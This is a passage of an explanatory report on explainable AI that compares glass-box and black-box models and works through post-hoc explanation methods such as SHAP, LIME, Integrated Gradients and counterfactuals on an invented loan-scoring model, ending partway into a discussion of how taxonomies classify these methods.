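# Explainable AI: how its methods are classified and tested, and the choice between black-box and glass-box models

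## What do "black box" and "glass box" mean?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Part of the field takes black boxes, which are models that a person cannot follow, and explains them after training. The rest builds glass-box models, in which a person can see directly how the input leads to the output.

A model here is a formula or program that turns the description of a case into an output. The items in the description are called features, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The output is called a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as with the label "benign" for a tumour. A training algorithm sets the numbers in the formula, called parameters or weights, by adjusting them until the predictions match known answers for past cases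 as closely as possible. Developers then usually judge the trained model by its accuracy on cases they held back from training.

### Why people want predictions explained

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for explanation to a mismatch between what accuracy on cases held back from training measures and what matters once people use the model. A hiring model, for instance, should improve productivity while also being ethical and legal, but developers typically cannot optimise for ethics and legality directly.

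The best-known case of the mismatch comes from medicine. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, retells how Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model on the records of past pneumonia patients to help a hospital decide whom to admit. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 times in 100, which is a good result by the usual measure. But it also rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that admitted patients by the model's ratings would have withheld that treatment. More testing on the same records could not have exposed the fault, because the records did contain the pattern. An analysis of how the model used each feature exposed it, and because the developers could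 edit the model, they could remove the asthma effect before deployment.

Engineers want explanations for this kind of debugging, but a person who has been turned down wants them for other reasons. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) contrasts the questions of a system's builders (does it work as intended, does it comply with equality law?) with those of the people it classifies, who want to know whether they were treated fairly and how they could get a better result next time. Lipton sets a fairly demanding standard for explanations used to contest a decision. They should rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and there should be a way to change the decision if someone does.

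Scientists may care little about individual predictions and instead hope that the model has found an association worth testing, as a simple regression might find between smoking and lung cancer. Training doesn't guarantee that the association is causal, so an explanation of the model gives scientists a hypothesis to test by experiment.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, interprets the regulation as requiring an explanation but not a readable model, and says it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate or complete. A lender could perhaps satisfy such a rule by giving the applicant an explanation that contains no accurate information about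 the model.

### Two senses of "black box"

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes two reasons people call a model a black box. Its function may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep the function secret. Some models are black boxes for both reasons.

COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, seems to be secret but not complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, without a machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its published documentation that the model would be readable if the company disclosed it. It draws on more than 130 factors, and outsiders cannot check how it combines them. A deep neural network is complicated even when its developers have released everything, but outsiders then know its input variables and the form of its calculation, and they can run experiments on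 it. With a secret model, they may not even be able to submit a test case. Owners who want to keep a model secret also have a reason to make it complicated, because competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

Disclosing a model's workings does not make them less complex. A neural network passes its input through layers of small calculations, each of which multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. Anyone with the weights can repeat every step and get the same output, but they still will not know why the network produced that output rather than another because, as Mittelstadt and colleagues put it, the internal state of such a model may consist of millions of interdependent values. The interdependence is the harder part of the problem, because the effect of one weight depends on the values of the others, so a reader cannot interpret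 each weight separately and combine the results. This is also true of large language models with published weights.

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* (2016) adds a third source of opacity, technical illiteracy, to secrecy and scale. Most people cannot read code or a regression table, so a model may be a glass box to a statistician and a black box to a loan applicant. Anyone who claims that "a person" can follow a model should specify what kind of person they mean.

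### What makes a model readable

It also needs to specify what the person is supposed to follow. Lipton distinguishes between transparency of the whole model, of its parts and of the algorithm that trained it.

A model has **simulatability** if a person can consider all of it at once and, given an input, work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human capacity limits the range. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Lipton also notes that the term is ambiguous for decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions that end in predictions. A person can easily follow one applicant through a tree twelve questions deep, but can't take in the whole tree, which can have up to 4,096 endings.

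**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A question in a decision tree, such as "is diastolic blood pressure over 150?", meets this condition. A model with anonymous or heavily processed features does not, even if its formula is short. Lipton warns against relying too much on this property even when a model has it. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who took that weight for a fact about vaccines could be badly misled, even though the weight itself is easy to read.

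**Algorithmic transparency** is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton finds no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training procedures work well in practice but may fail on a new problem.

The relationship between the three is not fully settled. The widely used survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, nests them, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not require this. A decision tree with three questions about columns labelled V1, V2 and V3 is easy to simulate but not decomposable, because nobody can say what the questions mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps all three names but uses "algorithmic transparency" to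 mean an open path from input to output rather than a well-understood training procedure. Below, the term keeps Lipton's meaning.

No family of models has these properties automatically. Lipton argues that a linear model with a great many features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin, who is far more confident than Lipton about the value of readable models, also describes a spectrum and denies that one definition could suit every domain. "Glass box" is therefore a judgement about a particular model, including its size and features, and borderline cases do not make the distinction invalid.

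### Explanations and the methods that produce them

A glass-box model can serve as its own explanation, while a black-box model has to be explained by running a separate procedure on it after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Lipton compares post-hoc explanations to the reasons people give for their own choices, which can be informative even though they do not reveal how the brain works.

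*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three parts of post-hoc explanation: the *explanandum* is what someone wants explained, the *explanation* is the procedure, and the *explanans* is the information that the procedure outputs. Suppose a neural network labels a photograph "bird". The labelling is the explanandum. The GradCAM algorithm is the explanation, and the heatmap it draws over the photograph, marking the regions that supposedly determined the label, is the explanans. The viewer then draws conclusions from the heatmap, a separate step that the paper calls interpretation.

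The separation matters most when the heatmap looks odd. If it highlights the sky and not the bird, the network may be relying on the sky, or the algorithm may have produced a wrong heatmap for a network that relies on the bird. The heatmap alone cannot show which is true. A sensible-looking heatmap is no safer, because a faulty algorithm can make a faulty network look sound.

The Latin terms have not caught on, and most authors use "explanation" for the output. The sections below also use "explanation" in this sense, and use "explanation method" for the procedure.

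The terms "interpretable" and "explainable" are less settled. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning", and counted post-hoc explanation as one kind of it. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the two words almost interchangeably. For Rudin, an interpretable model is readable in itself, while "explainable" machine learning adds a second model to account for a black box. According to *NEWRON* (2021), Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as an active one, which covers whatever is done to clarify how the model works. Ten years after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. To avoid relying on either word alone, the rest of this report uses "explainable AI" for the whole field, "glass-box model" for a model that a person can read,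 and "post-hoc explanation" for an account of a trained model that a separate method produces.

### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

Explanation was easier in the earliest systems, because people had written the rules. MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections by chaining together if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained its reasoning by printing, in English, the rules it had used. When it requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed its current goal, the conditions it had already established and the rule that needed the missing fact. A second WHY moved one link up the chain, and HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier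 conclusion.

The limits of this appeared when William Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight. Anybody can read that rule, Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, but the system doesn't contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN also couldn't give a medical reason for trying one rule before another, because the order was often just the order in which the builders had typed them in. A successor, NEOMYCIN, added explicit problem-solving strategies to fill part of the gap, though *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) judges that the excess detail in its explanations might burden users. A perfectly readable model shows how it reaches an output, but not necessarily the facts about the world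 that make the output right.

Programs like MYCIN had explained themselves by restating their hand-written rules. Machine learning systems often had no such rules to restate, because training algorithms set their parameters. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, identifies three generations of explanation systems since the 1970s: expert systems, tutoring programs and the recent revival. It predicts that researchers in the third will relearn many lessons of the first.

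DARPA paid for a good part of that revival. Its Explainable AI programme began in May 2017 and ran for four years, with eleven teams developing systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the managers chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to signal their interest in psychology. The programme funded both branches of the field. Some teams altered deep networks to form more explainable features, some built models with a readable structure, and some treated a finished model as a black box and inferred a simpler approximation from its inputs and outputs.

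Readable models have a long history. Rudin cites a points system for parole decisions that was made by hand in 1928. Around 2018, explaining black boxes and building glass boxes became rival approaches. Rudin argued that developers should build glass boxes for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, and much of the later literature supports or opposes that view.

### The loan model

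An invented lender supplies the worked numbers from here on. Its model has three features, each either 1 or 0. A is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, B is 1 if the applicant has low debt, and C is 1 if the applicant has missed no payments. The model computes

score = 10 + 30B + 40AC

and the lender grants the loan at a score of 60 or more. The last term multiplies A by C, so it adds its 40 points only when both are 1. The formula is short enough to work out by hand, which makes the model a glass box. That is its use here: one can treat it as a black box, apply an explanation method, and check the result against the formula.

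The applicant in the examples has a steady income, low debt and no missed payments. This applicant scores 10 + 30 + 40 = 80 and so gets the loan. Many methods also need a baseline, an input that stands for the features being absent. Here the baseline is an applicant with none of the three, who scores 10.

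## How do the main kinds of explanation work?

Most post-hoc methods either run the trained model on altered versions of one input or examine the model's internals. They return something a person can read, such as a list of numbers, a small decision tree or a sentence.

Most of the methods below date from 2016 and 2017 and are still in use. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual generators among the influential ones. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, reported by 70.6%, and respondents named 16 different techniques for it. In choosing a method, 52.9% were guided by ease of implementation or good documentation, and only 29.4% by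 rigorous research backing. The sample is small, but the range of techniques matters because two sound ones can rank the same features in opposite orders, as the loan model shows.

### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest kind of feature attribution compares the model's output with and without each feature. For example, a model gives a score of 80 to an applicant with steady income, low debt and no missed payments. Setting steady income to its baseline value of 0 lowers the score to 40, so steady income gets the difference, 40 points. The score is 50 without low debt and 40 with a missed payment, so low debt gets 30 points and having no missed payments gets 40.

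*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods all work by removing features and measuring the effect on the model. They differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise the results. Occlusion, for example, blanks out one patch of a photograph at a time. A permutation test shuffles one column of the whole dataset and measures how much worse the predictions get, which makes it a global method. Other methods train a new model without the feature.

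Removal takes only one run of the model per feature, plus one for the original input. But the three attributions add up to 110, while the applicant scores only 70 points above the baseline. The 40 points for having both A and C disappear when either one is removed, so the method counts them twice. It can also miss points entirely. If the lender awarded the 40 points for *either* a steady income *or* a clean payment record, removing one of them alone would change nothing, and both would get 0. Covert and colleagues warn that correlated features can similarly all get attributions near zero, even when they matter a great deal as a group.

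One can also start from the baseline and add a single feature. Low debt then gets 30 points and the other two features get none, because neither adds any points on its own.

### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the choice between these two starting points by averaging over all of them. They come from game theory, where the problem is to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of the extra profit that the employee brings to every possible group of colleagues. For a model, the features are the players. If d is the number of features and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, feature i gets

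φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i, so one can also calculate the value by adding the features in every order and averaging.

The loan model's three features can be added in six orders. Low debt (B) adds 30 points wherever it comes in the order, so B gets 30. Steady income (A) adds 40 points if C is already present and nothing otherwise. C comes before A in three of the six orders, so A gets 20, and by the same reasoning so does C. The three values add up to 70, which is the applicant's score of 80 minus the baseline of 10.

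Low debt (B) is therefore the least important feature by removal and the most important by Shapley values. Both methods describe the model correctly, but they measure different things. Removal measures how many points this applicant would lose if one feature were lost, and losing A or C would lower the score more than losing B. Shapley values divide the 70 points among the features, and A and C share 40 of them. An applicant who worries about losing a job needs the removal values, while someone who wants to know where the score came from needs the Shapley values.

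The case for Shapley values is mostly mathematical. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove that they are the only additive attributions with three properties. First, the attributions and the base value must add up to the output. Second, a missing feature must get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. Removal fails the first property on the loan model because its attributions add up to 110 points instead of 70.

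### What SHAP approximates

The formula needs a value of v(S) for every set of features, but most models can't run with a feature missing. SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, defines v(S) as the model's average output over cases that match the applicant on the features in S. This conditional expectation is hard to estimate because it depends on how the absent features vary given the present ones. Lundberg and Lee offer two simplifications. One assumes the features are independent, so software can fill the gaps with values from any past cases. The other also assumes the model is linear and fills each gap with the feature's average. For the loan model, this could mean an applicant with 0.6 of a steady income.

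Averaging over past cases changes the results. If half of past applicants have each feature, independently of the other two, the average score is 35. That leaves 45 points to share out, and A, B and C get 15 each. Low debt, which ranked first before, now ties with the other two features, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

A different single baseline can also change the ranking. Someone with a steady income and nothing else also scores 10, but using that person as the baseline changes the Shapley values to 0 for A, 30 for B and 40 for C, because the applicant and the baseline do not differ in A. Even the coding of a column can matter. In an example from Chen and colleagues with an all-zeros baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data record men as 0, and −10 if they record men as 1, although the two models are equivalent.

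Using the true conditional expectation does not settle the matter either. Suppose the lender's records contain a fourth column that always equals B and that the formula ignores. Anyone who knows the copy also knows B, so the conditional version gives the copy as many points as B. Filling in absent features without regard to the present ones gives the copy no points. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variants give such different results that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning. This seems right as a criticism of how people cite the theorem. The theorem proves that there is one fair division once v is fixed, but somebody still has to choose v. That choice remains open in recent work. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in absent features: random draws from the data, draws conditional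 on the present features, and draws that follow a causal model.

Calculating Shapley values exactly can also take a lot of computation, since three features make eight sets but thirty make more than a billion. General-purpose software therefore samples some of the sets, which introduces random error. In practice, a SHAP value is usually an estimate of one of several possible Shapley values. Some faster algorithms are designed for particular kinds of model, such as Tree SHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees. Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms in all.

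### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow an approach that takes less computation, because the software that trains them can already compute gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. To apply this to the loan model, let A, B and C take any value between 0 and 1. At the applicant's input the gradients are 40, 30 and 40, the same as the removal values. At the baseline they are 0, 30 and 0.

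A gradient shows only how the output responds to small changes around one input, so it can be misleading where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x is assigned no importance even though it alone determines the output.

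Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and collects the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the loan model, the gradient for A rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 40 at the applicant. Its average is 20, so A gets 20 points, while B gets 30 and C gets 20. The exact attributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline, which here is 70 points. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps. With 20 steps, the attributions are 21, 30 and 21, which total 72 points instead of 70. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the total with the difference in outputs and add steps if the gap is too large.

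Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree for this model, but they can differ for others. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 0 and 0 in the baseline and 1 and 3 in the case being explained. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to that case. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither input raises the output until the other has been added. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". Their argument about computation is stronger, since a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

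They also argued that theirs was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four replacements, each based on a different set of assumptions.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a fault in a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but the network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

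### Fitting a simple model nearby: LIME

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the black box. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single input. LIME needs only the ability to run the black box, and it returns a short list of weighted features.

It begins by describing the input in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches of a photograph are visible. It then creates thousands of variants by deleting some of these parts at random, runs the black box on each, and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. Finally it fits a linear model g to the black box's outputs f by minimising

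Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where π(z) is the weight of variant z and Ω penalises complexity, usually by capping the number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

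The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so there is no need to sample. With equal weight on all eight, the best linear fit is 20A + 30B + 20C:

| Features present | Loan model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 20 |
| A and B | 40 | 50 |
| A and C | 50 | 40 |
| B and C | 40 | 50 |
| A, B and C | 80 | 70 |

The surrogate's scores are all off by 10 points because no sum of separate terms can reproduce the product AC. Its decisions are still all correct, since only the last applicant reaches 60 in either column.

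Equal weights, however, ignore nearness, which is central to LIME. If each missing feature halves a variant's weight, B keeps its coefficient of 30, while A and C rise to about 27. If each missing feature cuts the weight to a third, all three coefficients are 30. If it cuts the weight to a quarter, A and C reach 32 and exceed B. So the ranking depends on how quickly the weights fall, a setting that Lundberg and Lee say LIME chooses by rule of thumb.

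Covert and colleagues show that LIME can produce the same values as the other methods, depending on how it weights the variants. Giving weight only to variants that lack at most one feature produces the removal values, here 40, 30 and 40. Lundberg and Lee derived another set of weights that produces Shapley values for any model. Their Kernel SHAP is LIME with those weights and no penalty for complexity, and it forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly at the original input and at the baseline. For the loan model, the result is 10 + 20A + 30B + 20C. Equal weights give the same coefficients here, but they would not if the formula multiplied three features together.

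Sampling adds another source of variation on larger problems. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) studies the uncertainty introduced by fitting a LIME surrogate, which users could easily overlook if they see only the final weights. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves noted that a linear surrogate may fail if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, and that deleting patches of a photograph can't explain a model that responds to the photograph's overall sepia tone.

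A later method called Anchors returns a rule instead of weights. It searches for a condition that almost guarantees the output, whatever the other features are. For an applicant the lender refused, "missed a payment" is such a condition, because nobody with C = 0 can reach 60. For the successful applicant, the shortest rule is the full list of A, B and C.

### Imitating the whole model with a tree

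Unlike LIME's surrogate, which holds only near one input, a global surrogate is supposed to hold for all inputs, so it is useful to an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves in general. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a decision tree as the global surrogate. They train the tree to match the black box's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct.

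An ordinary tree-growing algorithm soon runs short of data because each question divides the remaining cases, leaving only a few in the deepest branches. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by generating as many new inputs as they need and labelling them with the black box. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), their algorithm first fits a statistical model to the clusters in the training data. This helps keep the new inputs realistic. They tested the method on a random forest, a black box made of many trees, that predicted diabetes risk. The single extracted tree imitated the forest more accurately than the alternatives they tried, and it exposed a causal problem in the model that a physician confirmed. In a companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), they also use extracted trees to check whether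 a model depends on prejudiced features.

A tree needs only three tests to reproduce all eight of the lender's decisions: whether the applicant has a steady income, has low debt and has missed no payments. Failing any test leads to refusal. But nobody could recover the 30 and the 40 from this tree, and it would fit any lender with the same three requirements equally well. A tree that reproduces the scores needs six endings. Anyone who uses a surrogate should therefore specify which output it imitates.

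### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have changed a model's decision about them. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The explanation is an input close to the original for which the model gives the desired output.

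To find it, they keep the model fixed and search over inputs x′ for the solution to

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time to put a larger penalty on the difference between the output and y′, until that difference is small enough.

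The explanation depends heavily on d, the measure of distance between the original input and the changed one. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, and asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. They first measured distance by adding up the squared changes, which produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 where the data allow only 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search changed the earlier grades instead, in one case to an impossible 8.4. They then added up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, which favours changing only a few features. For one Black student, the resulting explanation was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam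 and been white.

A counterfactual that changes a person's race to get a different output is evidence that the model depends on race. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

For the loan model, one can measure the size of a counterfactual by counting the features that change. The successful applicant would score 40 without a steady income, 50 without low debt and 40 with a missed payment. All three scores are below 60, so there are three equally small counterfactuals, and software that returns only one has to pick it arbitrarily. An applicant with a steady income, low debt and a missed payment has only one smallest counterfactual, which is to have no missed payment. The baseline applicant would need to change all three features.

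Wachter and colleagues suggest running the search from several random starting points and keeping the different answers. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which builds variety into the search and also considers whether the person could carry out the changes. DiCE is still in use, and the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it as well suited to finance and healthcare. The review also covers CFNOW, a newer tool that first finds any input that changes the result and then improves that input.

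The advice may not work in real life because the basic method treats features as independent. For example, it may recommend a higher income without accounting for how a new job could affect the applicant's debts. Popoola and Sheppard describe variants that use a causal model to include such effects.

### Testing for a concept: TCAV

These methods all describe the model in terms of its inputs, which is awkward when the inputs are pixels, because people don't think of a zebra as a set of brightness values. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) instead measures how much a network's output depends on an idea that the user supplies, such as stripes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define the idea with as few as 30 example pictures of striped things.

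The user also supplies a set of random pictures and chooses one of the network's layers. Each picture produces a long list of numbers in that layer, called its activations, which can be treated as a point in space. A linear classifier then learns to separate the points for striped pictures from those for random ones. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, pointing towards the striped side. In effect, it is the direction in which the layer's activations correspond to more striped pictures.

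TCAV then calculates, for each of a set of zebra photographs, whether a small move in that direction would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs for which it would rise. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that more stripiness would raise the "zebra" score for nine out of ten photographs, but it doesn't measure how large the increase would be.

Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

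TCAV needs access to the network's internals, and it can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of. It can't be used on the loan model, which has no internal layers and whose features people already have words for. Concept-based explanation was the most common topic, at 31%, when Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. That figure includes work on sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts without supplying examples. Feature attribution, the favourite of their survey respondents, accounted for 18%.

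### Examples and influential training data

An explanation can also consist of examples. A doctor might find it easier to judge a diagnosis after seeing similar past patients than after reading a list of weights. Some methods select *prototypes*, which are typical training examples, and *criticisms*, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

Similarity does not show that an example had any effect on the model, though. To establish that, one could delete it, train the model again and see whether the prediction changes, but repeating this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. They start from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a case, and calculate how the loss on a test case would respond to giving one training example slightly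 more weight:

influence = −∇L(test case)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training example)

The last term is the direction in which the training example shifts the model's parameters. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data limits that shift, and the first term converts the change in parameters into a change in loss on the test case. Multiplying the result by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, estimates how much deleting the example would change that loss.

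Koh and Liang checked the estimates by retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits without some of its most influential examples, and the predicted changes closely matched the real ones. The derivation assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, which is generally untrue of neural networks, but they report that the estimates are still useful for these models. They also found training images labelled 7 that made the model worse at recognising a test image of a 7, because the model represented them very differently from the test image. A search for similar images would have missed this effect.

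Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores, so interpreting a score requires knowing which one applies. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive score means extra weight on the training example would increase the error. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, reverses the sign, so a positive score means the example supports the prediction.

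Nobody trained the loan model, so there are no training cases that could have influenced it. Few researchers seem to work on tracing outputs to training data at present. It was the topic of only 2% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed.

### Generated text

Language models can put explanations into sentences, which most people prefer to a table of numbers. In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024), DiCE generates several counterfactuals for a person whose income a classifier predicts to be less than $50,000 a year. A language model then turns the set into an explanation for someone without technical training. Language models can also write reasons for their own answers, but those reasons do not come from a separate method that anyone could check.

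In the DiCE arrangement, the language model rewrites another method's output without examining the classifier, so its text inherits that method's limits and may add mistakes. Even without mistakes, the choice of method determines what the applicant reads. A language model could write that low debt contributed most to the score if given the loan model's Shapley values, that low debt mattered least if given the removal values, and that all three features were essential if given the counterfactuals. Each sentence would accurately report its source, but an applicant who received only one couldn't know that the others were possible.

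## How are explanation methods classified, and why do the taxonomies disagree?

A developer choosing among these methods can consult a taxonomy, which sorts them into classes. But there are many taxonomies, and they often put the same method in different classes. When writing *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) knew of six papers from 2021 alone that contained a taxonomy. Some of the disagreement arises because the taxonomies serve different purposes, but much of it comes from overlapping classes, imprecise names and mistakes.

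### The shared dimensions

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found three distinctions common to most of them. *Stage* separates glass-box models, which many taxonomies call ante hoc, from post-hoc methods. *Applicability* separates methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs (model-agnostic) from those that need the internals of a particular kind of model (model-specific). *Scope* separates explanations of one output (local) from explanations of the whole model (global).

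All three distinctions have intermediate cases. An explanation may cover a group of similar applicants, which is more than one output but less than the whole model. DeepRED, a method that extracts rules from a neural network, needs the outputs of the network's layers but not its full architecture. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) therefore puts a hybrid class between model-agnostic and model-specific. It also includes self-explaining models, which produce an explanation as an extra output. Such a model is not necessarily a glass box, because a network that outputs a label and a sentence explaining it can be as hard to follow as one that outputs only the label.

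The three dimensions are not quite independent, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which covers models that analyse images of tissue, describes them that way. Vilone and Longo (2021) point out in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* that ante-hoc methods are always model-specific, since each one is part of the model it explains. Two of the eight possible combinations are therefore empty, and a field may make little use of some of the other six. In pathology, most methods are post hoc, model-specific and local.

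Four more dimensions are common. *Functioning* is how a method gets its information, for example by altering inputs or reading gradients. *Result* is the kind of information it returns, such as a surrogate model, an example or feature importance (the usual name in taxonomies for feature attribution). *Output format* is how the result appears to the user. *Problem type* is the kind of prediction the method can explain, either a label (classification) or a number (regression).

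The loan model shows why functioning, result and output format need separate entries. Shapley values add features in every possible order, Integrated Gradients collects gradients, and LIME, here with equal weights, fits a surrogate. All three methods give low debt 30 points and the other two features 20 points each. The lender could show the applicant those three numbers as a list, a bar chart or a sentence.

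Vilone and Longo consider output format the most useful dimension for someone choosing a method, and they sort more than 200 articles into numerical, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed explanations. In their view, numbers are compact, but many people find them dull and hard to understand. They think rules suit developers, who want an accurate account of the model's logic, while the general public prefers a story about which features contributed most. The evidence for this difference between developers and the public is thin, because Vilone and Longo take it from a 1989 paper by Wick and Thompson and do not test it on users.

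### Four ways to build a taxonomy

The eleven papers in Speith's review use these dimensions in four ways. One paper, by Samek and Müller, sorts methods mainly by functioning. Its classes include methods that alter inputs near the case being explained, methods that use the model's structure, such as its gradients, and "meta-explanations", which combine the output of other methods. Speith recommends this approach to people who want to develop new methods, because it shows them which techniques exist.

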